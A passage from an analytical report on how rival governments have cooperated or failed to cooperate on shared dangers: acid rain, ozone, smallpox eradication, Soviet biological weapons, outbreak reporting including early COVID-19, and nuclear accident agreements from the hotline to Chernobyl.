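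It is less convincing for France, which decided in 1974 to build many nuclear reactors, a number of which opened in the early 1980s. That decision had not yet affected France's emissions in the 1970s, so a twin chosen for its emissions in that decade cannot reflect it. Björkbom makes the same point about other countries that switched to nuclear power or gas. Isaksen also left out the Soviet Union and most of its allies because the collapse of their economies would have distorted the results. The study therefore does not measure whether the agreement restrained the Eastern bloc.

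The agreements seem to have reduced Western emissions by at most about a fifth, and possibly not at all. They probably had almost no effect on Soviet emissions. Emissions in European Russia fell 50.3% between 1980 and 1993, more than the 43% that planners had expected, but by then Russian industry was shrinking fast.

### Embarrassment

Levy (1993) gave the agreements more credit in *European acid rain*. He called the process "tote-board diplomacy", after the boards that show an audience how much each donor has pledged. He argued that the protocol worked mainly by showing everyone which governments had promised cuts and which had not. Those that had not had to explain their absence to foreign ministers and to newspapers at home.

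The Netherlands had often insisted that the cuts it made before 1980 should count towards the 30% Club's target. Canada would not invite the Netherlands to the 1984 meeting until it proved that it could manage the full 30% from 1980.

Britain's cuts are harder to explain. Critics called it "the dirty man of Europe". In 1986 it agreed to fit cleaning equipment to some of its largest coal-fired power stations, and two years later it accepted a European Community law that required much deeper cuts by 2003. In 1994 it signed a second sulphur protocol. Björkbom credits domestic politics rather than embarrassment. The government had defeated the coal miners' union and could now open up the energy industry, which made it easier to replace coal with gas. Embarrassment and domestic politics both favoured cuts, so the British example cannot show which mattered more. Britain was also subject to European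 Community law, which, unlike criticism, could be enforced in court.

Statistical studies could easily miss the effect that Levy described. If public comparison also led countries that had refused to ratify to cut their emissions further, as it may have led Britain to do, the difference between them and the ratifiers would understate the protocol's influence. But embarrassment depends on a public that can complain, and Polish and Soviet newspapers in 1985 were not free to campaign against their governments' power stations.

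### The ozone layer

Countries had much more to gain at home from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Because the gases spread around the world, everyone shares the damage.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer. If the United States had acted alone, its benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost. Such long-range estimates are uncertain, but the benefits would have exceeded the cost even if the estimates were wrong by a factor of 50.

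The Soviet Union also joined, after negotiators added a clause that let it finish factories it was already building. Rivalry did little to obstruct the agreement because the United States had strong reasons to act whatever Moscow did. Getting the Soviet side to comply was harder. In the mid-1990s Russia announced that it could not meet the deadline for ending CFC production, and foreign donors helped pay to close its remaining factories. The trade restrictions described by Barrett gave hesitant countries a reason to join, but countries that could not afford to comply needed financial help.

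### Dust over Seoul

China, South Korea and Japan now face the same upwind-downwind problem, and they are deeply suspicious of one another. Winds carry fine particles from Chinese factories, power stations and heating across the Yellow Sea, and many South Koreans blame China for their worst days of smog. In December 2018 a spokesman for China's environment ministry replied that Seoul's pollution came mainly from Seoul.

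Scientists from the three countries had been studying the question together for nearly two decades. They had planned to publish a summary in 2018, but China objected, and it came out in November 2019. For 2017 they estimated where the fine particles in the main cities of each country had come from:

| Source of the particles | In Chinese cities | In South Korean cities | In Japanese cities |
|---|---|---|---|
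| China | 91% | 32% | 25% |
| South Korea | 2% | 51% | 8% |
| Japan | 1% | 2% | 55% |

Both governments could cite these numbers in their favor. China was by far the largest foreign source of South Korea's pollution, but about half of the pollution came from South Korea itself. The figures are also annual averages, and China's share could be much higher on the smoggy days people remember. The study gave the three countries a common set of estimates, but it didn't settle the argument, and no binding limits followed.

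China nevertheless cut its average level of fine particles by about 40% between 2013 and 2020, because of the smog in its own cities. South Korea benefited without having to negotiate. It would have little to offer in a bargain anyway, since its own cuts would barely change the air in Beijing.

### What the blocs achieved

Europe began with talks, and the common danger was only part of the reason. Both blocs also wanted a subject to discuss that did not involve their armies, and pollution gave them one. The pollution meetings continued after détente collapsed, whereas the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983.

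The two sides exchanged more information than their level of trust would suggest because they could share figures on how much sulphur crossed each border, which mattered to the country on the other side but revealed little about where the factories were. The information also changed countries' interests. West Germany began to advocate cuts after it came to see itself as a victim, and EMEP's tables helped show most of Europe that it was receiving pollution from other countries.

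The rivalry between the blocs contributed least to limiting emissions. The Soviet Union promised only what it had already planned, and the most reluctant polluters stayed out of the agreements. The agreements most likely had a real effect in Western countries that were not rivals. Europe's sulphur emissions had fallen by 60% by 2004, but much of the fall was due to fuel prices, gas pipelines, nuclear power and the collapse of communist industry.

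## Disease surveillance between hostile governments

Rival governments have cooperated more successfully against infectious disease than against air pollution, and they have eliminated one disease, smallpox. The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign in 1958, an American led it from Geneva, and it ended the natural spread of smallpox in 1977. During the same years, the Soviet military was secretly preparing to use smallpox as a weapon.

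### The campaign against smallpox

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. By the 1950s vaccination had largely driven the disease out of Europe and North America, but it was still widespread in Asia, Africa and South America. In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the WHO's annual meeting to eradicate it everywhere. It was the first annual meeting a Soviet delegation had attended since the WHO was founded ten years earlier.

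The historian Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* recounts Zhdanov's practical case for eradicating smallpox. The Soviet Union had eliminated its own smallpox by 1936, but travelers still brought in hundreds of cases a year from neighbors such as Iran and Afghanistan. Countries without the disease had to keep vaccinating as long as it survived anywhere, and ending it everywhere would cost less than that.

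The argument applied equally to the United States, which ignored it for seven years. Washington was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria and saw the smallpox plan as a Soviet bid for influence. Without American money, the smallpox program ran on $100,000 to $200,000 a year, with one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field.

The United States was spending $15 million to $20 million a year to control smallpox at home, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Manela puts the total cost of the global campaign at $98 million, so the United States could have paid for all of it and recovered the money within seven years. In the model of two states and one precaution, this is the easy case, where a state gains by acting alone. American officials in 1958 could not know that the campaign would succeed, and the malaria program soon gave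 them reason for doubt, but they also disliked the idea because it came from the Soviet Union.

The danger from smallpox was much the same in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson announced American support. But by then the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries, so Johnson wanted an inexpensive way to show goodwill. He told the world that as long as smallpox existed anywhere, "no country is safe from it". At home, one of his officials defended such health programs as a way to fight communism.

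The WHO began the campaign in earnest in 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year. Donald Henderson, of what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ran it from Geneva. The Soviet government at first complained that a Russian should have had the job, but it supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of vaccine. The United States gave $25 million directly and was the largest contributor to the WHO's budget.

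Vaccinating everyone proved impractical, so the teams switched to searching for outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each one, which made surveillance central to the campaign. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

Manela attributes the cooperation partly to neglect. Once the two governments had approved the program, their leaders paid little attention to it, and health officials settled problems among themselves. When some Soviet vaccine was poor, Henderson raised it privately. The WHO also took credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other, which eased each side's worry that its rival would gain more. Manela thinks Henderson's own account makes the relationship sound smoother than it was, but agrees that the campaign would have failed without both countries.

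The superpowers also didn't have to reveal much about themselves. The teams were looking for smallpox in countries such as India, Bangladesh and Nigeria, so Soviet and American doctors had no reason to inspect each other's hospitals.

### Smallpox as a weapon

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and storing such weapons. President Richard Nixon had ended the American program in 1969, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, ordered a secret expansion of his country's program in 1973. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* estimates that the Soviet program employed about 65,000 people, many of them in an organization posing as a civilian drug maker.

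Soviet planners reserved the most contagious diseases, plague and smallpox, for attacks on distant cities in an all-out war. They preferred less contagious ones near the front, partly for fear of infecting their own soldiers. Contagious diseases are a shared danger because an attacker cannot control their spread, and the planners tried to get around this by relying on distance. Commercial air travel would have made distance a poor defense, though planners who expected a nuclear war at the same time may not have cared.

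Henderson learned of the weapons work later, from Russian defectors. In *From Russia without love*, he describes a secret effort to produce the virus in quantity while the Soviet Union was championing eradication. A hidden stock of the virus became more dangerous as countries stopped vaccinating, because fewer people were immune.

The weapons program may also have caused an outbreak during the campaign. In 1971 smallpox infected ten people in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea, and killed three. Local officials, who suspected the disease had come from Afghanistan, closed off the city and vaccinated more than 50,000 people. The first patient had been working on a research ship, and an American scientist's later analysis suggested that wind had carried the virus to her from a weapons test on an island (Tucker, 2002). The Soviet authorities kept the outbreak secret, even from the international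 campaign they were helping to supply.

The Biological Weapons Convention gave other countries little means of finding out, because it has no inspectors. According to NTI, a country that suspects another of a violation can consult that country or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Thirteen years of tainted meat

In early April 1979, workers at a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. Anthrax spores blew out over the southern part of the city and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

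American analysts had satellite images of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site, and second-hand reports from Soviet émigrés. This evidence made them suspicious but did not settle the matter. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who examined the evidence for the CIA, doubted the American explanation, and in 1988 he called the Soviet one plausible. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how Meselson changed his mind after Russia let his team visit in 1992. His team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

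Years of denial made it harder for the Soviet government to tell the truth. Hoffman (2010) published Kremlin papers from the last years of the Cold War in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed telling the West that it was investigating the accident and exchanging some information. The defense minister objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet statement about biological weapons, and the foreign ministry withdrew the idea the next day. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

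Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the 1979 leak from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk endangered nobody abroad. The Soviet government hid the leak because it was evidence that the country had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. If the laboratory had leaked smallpox instead, hiding it for the same reason would have put every country at risk.

Scientists outside the country where an outbreak begins may also keep quiet about its cause. In 1977 an influenza virus that had disappeared two decades earlier began to spread in China and the Soviet Union and then around the world. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the virus closely matched strains from 1949 and 1950, which suggests that somebody had kept it in a freezer. Chinese and Soviet scientists denied that it had escaped from a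 laboratory. Western scientists avoided the subject to protect their cooperation with them, which continued partly because of that silence. The laboratory explanation won wide acceptance only in 2009 and 2010.

### The duty to report

In 1952 the WHO set up a network of influenza laboratories, which collect samples from patients and send some of them to a few specialist centers. The centers compare the viruses, and the WHO recommends which strains the next vaccines should contain. Rivals have good reason to take part, since a country that shares its samples gets a vaccine better matched to the strains it faces. The United States has one of the centers in Atlanta, and China has had one in Beijing since 2010.

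Legal duties to report disease have a longer history. European governments first met to discuss cholera in 1851, and these conferences led to a bargain. As *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* summarizes it, governments would tell each other about outbreaks and, in return, limit restrictions on one another's trade. By the end of the twentieth century, the WHO's version of this bargain covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

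China therefore had no clear legal duty to report SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease. It told the WHO about 300 cases and five deaths on February 11, 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on November 16, 87 days before that report. By then, phone messages and a private email service for disease experts had already spread the news. SARS reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people, and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion.

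The WHO's members responded with the International Health Regulations of 2005, which took effect in 2007. Instead of listing a few diseases, the regulations ask four questions about any unusual event:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

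A government has 48 hours to assess an event. If it answers yes to any two of the assessment questions, it must notify the WHO within another 24 hours. It must always report cases of four diseases, including smallpox and SARS. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm unofficial reports, and the government must give a first answer within 24 hours. A government that fails to meet these requirements faces no penalty.

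Outbreak reporting has become faster. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* measured how far official WHO reports lagged behind a private alert service, and found that the gap shrank around the time of the new regulations. It also linked the lag to civil liberties, and *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* similarly linked it to press freedom. These findings don't prove that the regulations or a free press caused the improvement, but they fit the history of SARS, in which the Chinese government disclosed the outbreak after its citizens had.

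### Why a government might stay silent

Countries that report outbreaks often lose trade and travel as a result. Peru lost an estimated $770 million in exports and tourism after it reported cholera in 1991. In 2009 Russia and China banned pork from Mexico and some American states because of swine flu, although the WHO said people could not catch it from properly cooked pork. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, nearly a quarter of the WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that the organization had not recommended. In November 2021 South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days the United States, Britain and the European Union had restricted flights from southern Africa.

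Suppose that reporting an outbreak costs a country 4 in lost trade, that being exposed for hiding one costs it 10, and that a hidden outbreak might die out unnoticed abroad. The government does better to stay silent if it thinks the chance of exposure is below 40%. If reporting also brings vaccines and other help worth 2, that threshold falls to 20%. Mobile phones and independent reporters also strengthen the incentive to report, because they raise the chance of exposure.

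Weak health systems explain some delays in reporting outbreaks, since a clinic without a laboratory can't identify a new virus. In *Concealing Disease*, the political scientist Catherine Worsnop used data on how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to test whether unwillingness also caused delays, and found evidence that it did. Better laboratories would therefore not be enough if governments still expected to lose trade by reporting outbreaks.

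Evidence from Africa suggests that governments' reporting of the same disease changes with the consequences of admitting to it. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines reports of meningitis from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination rules, and fewer countries reported the disease. After 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccines to countries with outbreaks, and some countries that had not been reporting began to do so.

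Some of the pressure against reporting outbreaks is domestic. Field epidemiologists questioned for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* described political and bureaucratic obstacles within their own countries, as well as shortages of staff and tests. A local official who fears blame can delay a report before the national government has decided anything.

A government can also report an outbreak but withhold virus samples. Indonesia, which had more deaths from the H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending samples to the WHO's influenza network at the end of 2006. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. The vaccine would probably have been too expensive for many Indonesians, if they could get it at all.

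Supari's complaint about fairness won much sympathy, but she also suggested that the United States might use the samples to make biological weapons. American officials dismissed this, and no evidence supported it. But the Soviet program had shown that a government could give away vaccine against a virus while making weapons from it, so an American denial could not settle the question for anyone who already distrusted the United States.

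The dispute led to a WHO agreement in 2011. Companies that use the influenza network's samples now help fund the network and promise a share of their pandemic vaccines or other products. In effect, countries with viruses trade samples for money and medical products from countries with drug companies. The agreement has held up fairly well, though it covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic.

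### After SARS

The United States and China worked closely together in the decade after SARS. The American CDC helped train Chinese epidemiologists and kept staff in Beijing, some of them inside China's disease-control agency. In March 2013 Chinese scientists identified a new bird flu, H7N9, in three patients. China told the WHO almost at once, published the virus's genetic sequence, and sent samples to the United States and other countries within weeks. The next year Chinese and American teams both fought Ebola in Sierra Leone.

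Disease cooperation between the United States and China weakened as their rivalry grew. In August 2018, as the two governments were imposing tariffs on each other, The New York Times reported that China had been withholding newer H7N9 samples from the United States for over a year. The CDC also reduced its staff in China, from about 47 in January 2017 to 14 in early 2020, according to Reuters. Those who left included an American adviser who trained field epidemiologists inside China's disease control agency. Her post ended in July 2019, about five months before COVID-19 appeared.

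The CDC denied that losing the adviser had kept it from getting information. It may be right about the most important facts, because Chinese officials were restricting what even their own scientists could say. But people who share an office hear rumors before anyone writes a report, and a few days' warning in December would have been valuable.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

| Date | Inside China | What other countries learned |
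|---|---|---|
| December 30–31, 2019 | Wuhan's health commission warned hospitals about an unexplained pneumonia. | Copies of the warning leaked online. The commission then announced 27 cases, and WHO staff found the announcement on its website. |
| January 1–3, 2020 | A laboratory sequenced the virus. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues. National officials told laboratories not to publish without permission. | The WHO asked for confirmation on January 1, and China reported 44 cases on January 3. The head of China's disease-control agency telephoned his American counterpart. |
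| January 6 | China did not take up an American offer to send experts. | The United States knew of the outbreak but had no team there. |
| January 11–12 | Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released the genetic sequence without official permission. Authorities closed its laboratory the next day. | Scientists abroad began to design tests and vaccines. |
| January 14 | The head of the national health commission privately told provincial officials to prepare for a major emergency. | The WHO repeated that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of spread between people. |
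| January 20 | The government sent the physician Zhong Nanshan to speak on television. | Zhong confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. |
| January 30 | Wuhan had been closed off for a week. | The WHO declared an international emergency. |

China announced the Wuhan outbreak faster than it had announced SARS. The announcement came 23 days after the first patient China later identified fell ill, on December 8, compared with 87 days in 2003. But the early reports left out what other governments most needed to know, whether people were infecting each other. Confirmation that they were came 20 days after the announcement. At the 4.2-day doubling time that Chinazzi and colleagues estimated, infections would have grown about 27-fold in that time.

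China replied to the WHO on January 3, after two days, a small delay beyond the one day the regulations allow. The telephone call between the two disease-control chiefs shows that a working incident channel existed, but too little information passed through it. More staff in Beijing or a faster telephone line would not have changed the instructions given to Chinese laboratories.

Two American scientists eventually joined a WHO mission that toured China from February 16, 41 days after the first offer. By then the United States had barred most foreigners who had recently been in China, against the WHO's advice, and China complained that this spread fear. Later studies of travel bans suggest that the American measure at best delayed the virus's spread. It also confirmed what Chinese officials could have predicted, that reporting an outbreak can lead other countries to impose travel restrictions.

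### The quarrel over origins

In March 2020 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that American soldiers might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and President Trump began to call it the "Chinese virus". In April Trump stopped American payments to the WHO, accusing it of favoring China. CSIS instead explains the WHO's praise of Beijing as an attempt by its staff to get more information from a reluctant government without losing access. The praise did get a mission into the country, but it also led other governments to think China was being more open than it was.

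A WHO team visited Wuhan in early 2021 to study the origins of Covid-19 and, in a report written jointly with Chinese scientists, called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said this was premature. China then rejected a second investigation that would have included laboratories. In June 2025 a WHO expert group concluded that most available evidence pointed to an animal source, but that it could not rule out a leak because China had not supplied early patients' virus sequences or information on its laboratories' safety. American intelligence agencies remain divided on the virus's origin.

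China's secrecy proves little about the origin of the virus. Dhawan and colleagues list delayed government action and misinformation among the recurring features of laboratory outbreaks, but say their list can only suggest a laboratory origin, not establish one. The Chinese government also delayed action on SARS, which came from animals. A government that expects blame has reason to hide an outbreak whatever its cause, and once it has done so, others find its denials hard to believe even when they are true.

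The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak is a discouraging precedent for settling the origin of Covid-19 with evidence, because the answer came when a new government had no stake in defending the old account. Chinese leaders are still defending their own account, and any proposal to open the laboratories now raises the suspicion that it is an American attempt to assign guilt.

### Leaving the WHO

On January 20, 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, citing its handling of COVID-19 and complaining that China paid far less than the United States. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The organization lost its largest donor, and China promised it $500 million over five years. The administration judged that the WHO already served China, though one might have expected a government worried about relative gains to stay, since leaving gave its rival more influence.

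Trump's order also took the United States out of talks on a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted on May 20, 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favor, including China, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Russia.

Governments cannot yet sign the agreement because they have not finished its annex on pathogens. The annex would extend the influenza bargain to other diseases. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers would reserve 20% of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments for the WHO and provide at least half of that for free.

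Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, what governments must do when they detect one, and which laboratories and databases should take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). That month one of the agreement's architects warned about the danger of delay (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). In November the French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou, who had helped lead the original negotiations, returned to help run the annex talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

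After two weeks of meetings that ended on November 13, Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on access to pathogens and on sharing benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The new target is the WHO's annual meeting in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). After that, 60 countries would still have to ratify the agreement before it took effect.

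The main dispute is between richer countries with drug companies and poorer ones that expect to supply samples. Agreement between them would be useful, but it would not bring the United States back or make China more open about its laboratories. The United States has been seeking health agreements with individual governments, mostly in Africa, and some of these involve access to samples.

### Talk, information and restraint over disease

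Rivals have usually been willing to talk about disease. Soviet and American scientists had worked together on Albert Sabin's polio vaccine before Zhdanov went to Minneapolis, and *Vaccine Diplomacy* reports that they eventually tested it on 100 million young people in the Soviet Union. Governments have been more selective about sharing information. They shared it readily when it came from other countries or brought them a better vaccine, but withheld it when it might expose a weapon, a careless laboratory or an official's mistake.

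Restraint on biological weapons has depended very little on agreement between rivals. The United States gave up its program before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and the Soviet Union expanded its own after signing. The Convention has 190 members, according to SIPRI, but still has no inspectors. Talks on adding a system of checks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly because it feared exposing military and commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*. A newer working group ended its December 2025 session without a final report and scheduled another session, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

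The most successful inspections are very narrow in scope. Only two laboratories officially keep live smallpox virus, one at the CDC in Atlanta and one in Koltsovo, in Siberia. WHO teams have regularly visited both to check that they store it safely. The United States and Russia have accepted these visits because the inspectors are neutral and look at only one virus at a known site. Neither government has agreed to destroy its stock, though the WHO's members first set a date for that in the 1990s. If the visits continue, the WHO will have to inspect a laboratory in the United States, which has left the organization.

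## Nuclear accidents and the agreements that followed

A nuclear accident can endanger a rival country in two ways. A stray missile or a false alarm could lead one side to fire at the other by mistake, even if the accident itself did no damage, and a burning reactor sends radioactive dust wherever the wind blows. Governments have made separate agreements about weapons and reactors, but both kinds of agreement depend on somebody admitting that something has gone wrong.

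### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. Because a broadcast was faster than a diplomatic cable, Moscow announced by radio two days later that it would withdraw its missiles. Both governments had proposed a direct line between them in disarmament talks earlier that year, but they agreed on one only after the crisis (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Miscalculation*). When they signed the agreement in June 1963, President Kennedy (1963) called it a first step to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

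The hotline carried written messages. The U.S. Department of Defense estimated in *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes, and that translating an incoming message took about ten. If Soviet translators were equally fast, a question and its answer would take about half an hour. American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), so the answer might have arrived at the same time as the missiles.

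Governments have disclosed few uses of the hotline. The first was during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American planes heading for the area were going to help the ship. The Defense Department wrote in 1977 that presidents had chosen not to reveal any other uses, and that there had been few since 1967.

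### The 1971 agreement

On September 30, 1971, the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. According to Alberque and colleagues, the Soviet side had wanted safeguards against unauthorized launches, limits on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, and joint action against attacks by third countries. The Americans had mainly wanted each side to notify the other. The final text, published in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), commits each side to four main things:

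- It will maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and improve them "as it deems necessary".
- It will immediately report any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war.
- It will immediately report unidentified objects that its missile warning systems detect, or interference with those systems, if this could create a risk of nuclear war.
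- It will give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory towards the other side.

The agreement has no time limit, but it has no inspectors, and each government decides for itself whether an incident is dangerous enough to report. The Soviet Union got a general promise on safeguards but no limits on submarines or aircraft.

A 1976 protocol sped up warnings by giving each side six prepared messages, which it could send as a code word and a number instead of a full text. ATOM 111 meant a possible nuclear detonation, and ATOM 444 meant that an unarmed missile had strayed beyond its own country's territory after a failed launch. The protocol appears to have stayed secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). No use of the codes is publicly known.

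A false alarm like the one on November 9, 1979, might have called for a warning. American computers showed 250 and then 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles because software simulating an attack had fed into the live warning system. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on it. Other warning systems showed no launches, and officers soon concluded that the alarm was false.

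Washington seems not to have told Moscow. Five days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained through his ambassador rather than over the hotline, apparently after reading press reports. He asked how such an incident was possible and said that errors must be excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent", according to the text that Secretary of State Vance (1979) passed to President Jimmy Carter.

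The American reply took another 20 days. It called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, found gratuitously insulting. Washington could argue that the agreement did not apply, since its sensors had detected no real objects. Officials also had a reason to admit as little as possible. They were trying to persuade European allies to accept new American nuclear missiles, and they expected Moscow to use the false alarm to cast doubt on American control of those missiles.

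The Soviet Union did no better in September 1983, when its satellites wrongly reported several American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch, so the incident was further from war than the popular version suggests. Moscow never tried to explain this to Washington, though Podvig doubts that the Americans would have believed it.

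The best-known prompt warning followed an explosion on October 3, 1986, that damaged K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying about 30 nuclear warheads in the Atlantic. Gorbachev informed President Reagan two hours before the Soviet news agency reported the accident, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. The submarine sank three days after the explosion. Minutes published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that some Soviet leaders worried the Americans would salvage the wreck and learn its design. The head of the navy reassured them that the design was out of date.

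Gorbachev was about to meet Reagan in Iceland, and he had seen secrecy damage his country's reputation after the Chernobyl disaster that April. Those reasons probably mattered more than the 1971 agreement, which had been in force for 15 years.

### Two governments keep one secret

On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals, at the Mayak plant, which made plutonium for Soviet weapons. The explosion contaminated about 400 square miles and forced 10,000 people to leave their homes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. The Soviet government first admitted the accident in June 1989.

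American intelligence knew much earlier. The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, describes a CIA report from May 1958 that cited remarks by Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair. Rabl (2012) writes in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* that informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture by 1960. The agency did not publicize what it knew. When the exiled Soviet scientist Zhores Medvedev wrote about the accident in the 1970s, American government laboratories played down his account.

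Rabl's explanation is that Washington wanted to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford, its own plutonium plant. The CIA also had an ordinary reason for silence, since publishing what it knew could have exposed its sources. But the need to protect sources does not explain why the laboratories disputed Medvedev's account instead of saying nothing.

If Rabl is right, the two rivals had a shared interest in keeping the accident quiet, while people who lived near the plants lost the chance to ask how safe they were. Allies could also have an interest in secrecy. Eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full official report, partly for fear that it would make the US Congress less willing to share nuclear knowledge with Britain.

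The two governments could keep the Kyshtym accident secret because the wind carried nearly all the fallout over Soviet territory. If it had drifted over Scandinavia, neither could have done so for long.

### Chernobyl, day by day

| Date in 1986 | In the Soviet Union | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| April 26 | Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. during a test. | Wind began to carry the fallout towards Scandinavia. |
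| April 27 | Officials evacuated about 49,000 people from the nearby town of Pripyat, starting about 36 hours after the explosion. | Moscow had not warned other countries. |
| April 28 | Leaders discussed a public statement in the morning. State television read out a short one at about 9 p.m. | A worker set off a radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark power station. Swedish experts ruled out their own reactors and traced the fallout to the Soviet Union, where officials first denied knowing of an accident. |
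| April 29 | Soviet officials sought advice in Sweden and West Germany on fighting a graphite fire. | American satellites photographed the damaged reactor. |
| May 14 | Gorbachev spoke about the accident on television for the first time. He accused the West of lying about it and proposed an international system of early warning. | Governments began to prepare for talks. |
| August 25–29 | Soviet scientists gave a long technical account in Vienna. | Foreign experts praised their openness, though the account put too much blame on the operators and too little on the reactor's design. |

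The announcement came about 68 hours after the explosion. Sweden's questions probably hastened it but may not have been the only cause, because the Soviet leadership had already been discussing a statement. The first statement omitted how much radioactive material was heading toward other countries.

Swedish experts could identify the source because a reactor releases a recognizable mixture of radioactive substances, and weather records show where the air came from. A government that hides a large reactor accident is therefore much more likely to be caught than one that hides an outbreak of disease. In the earlier example of a country deciding whether to report an outbreak, staying silent was the better choice only if the chance of being caught was below 40%. For a reactor accident on Chernobyl's scale, that chance is close to 100%.

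The damage from Chernobyl was very uneven, and Ukraine, Belarus and Russia suffered most. In Britain, more than 1,000 miles away, the government restricted the sale of sheep from some upland farms until 2012. The United States, the Soviet Union's main rival, received only traces of fallout. But accidents also harm the nuclear industry abroad by frightening voters, as when Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. American nuclear companies therefore had reason to want safer Soviet reactors, even though little fallout from an accident would have reached the United States.

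### The conventions of 1986

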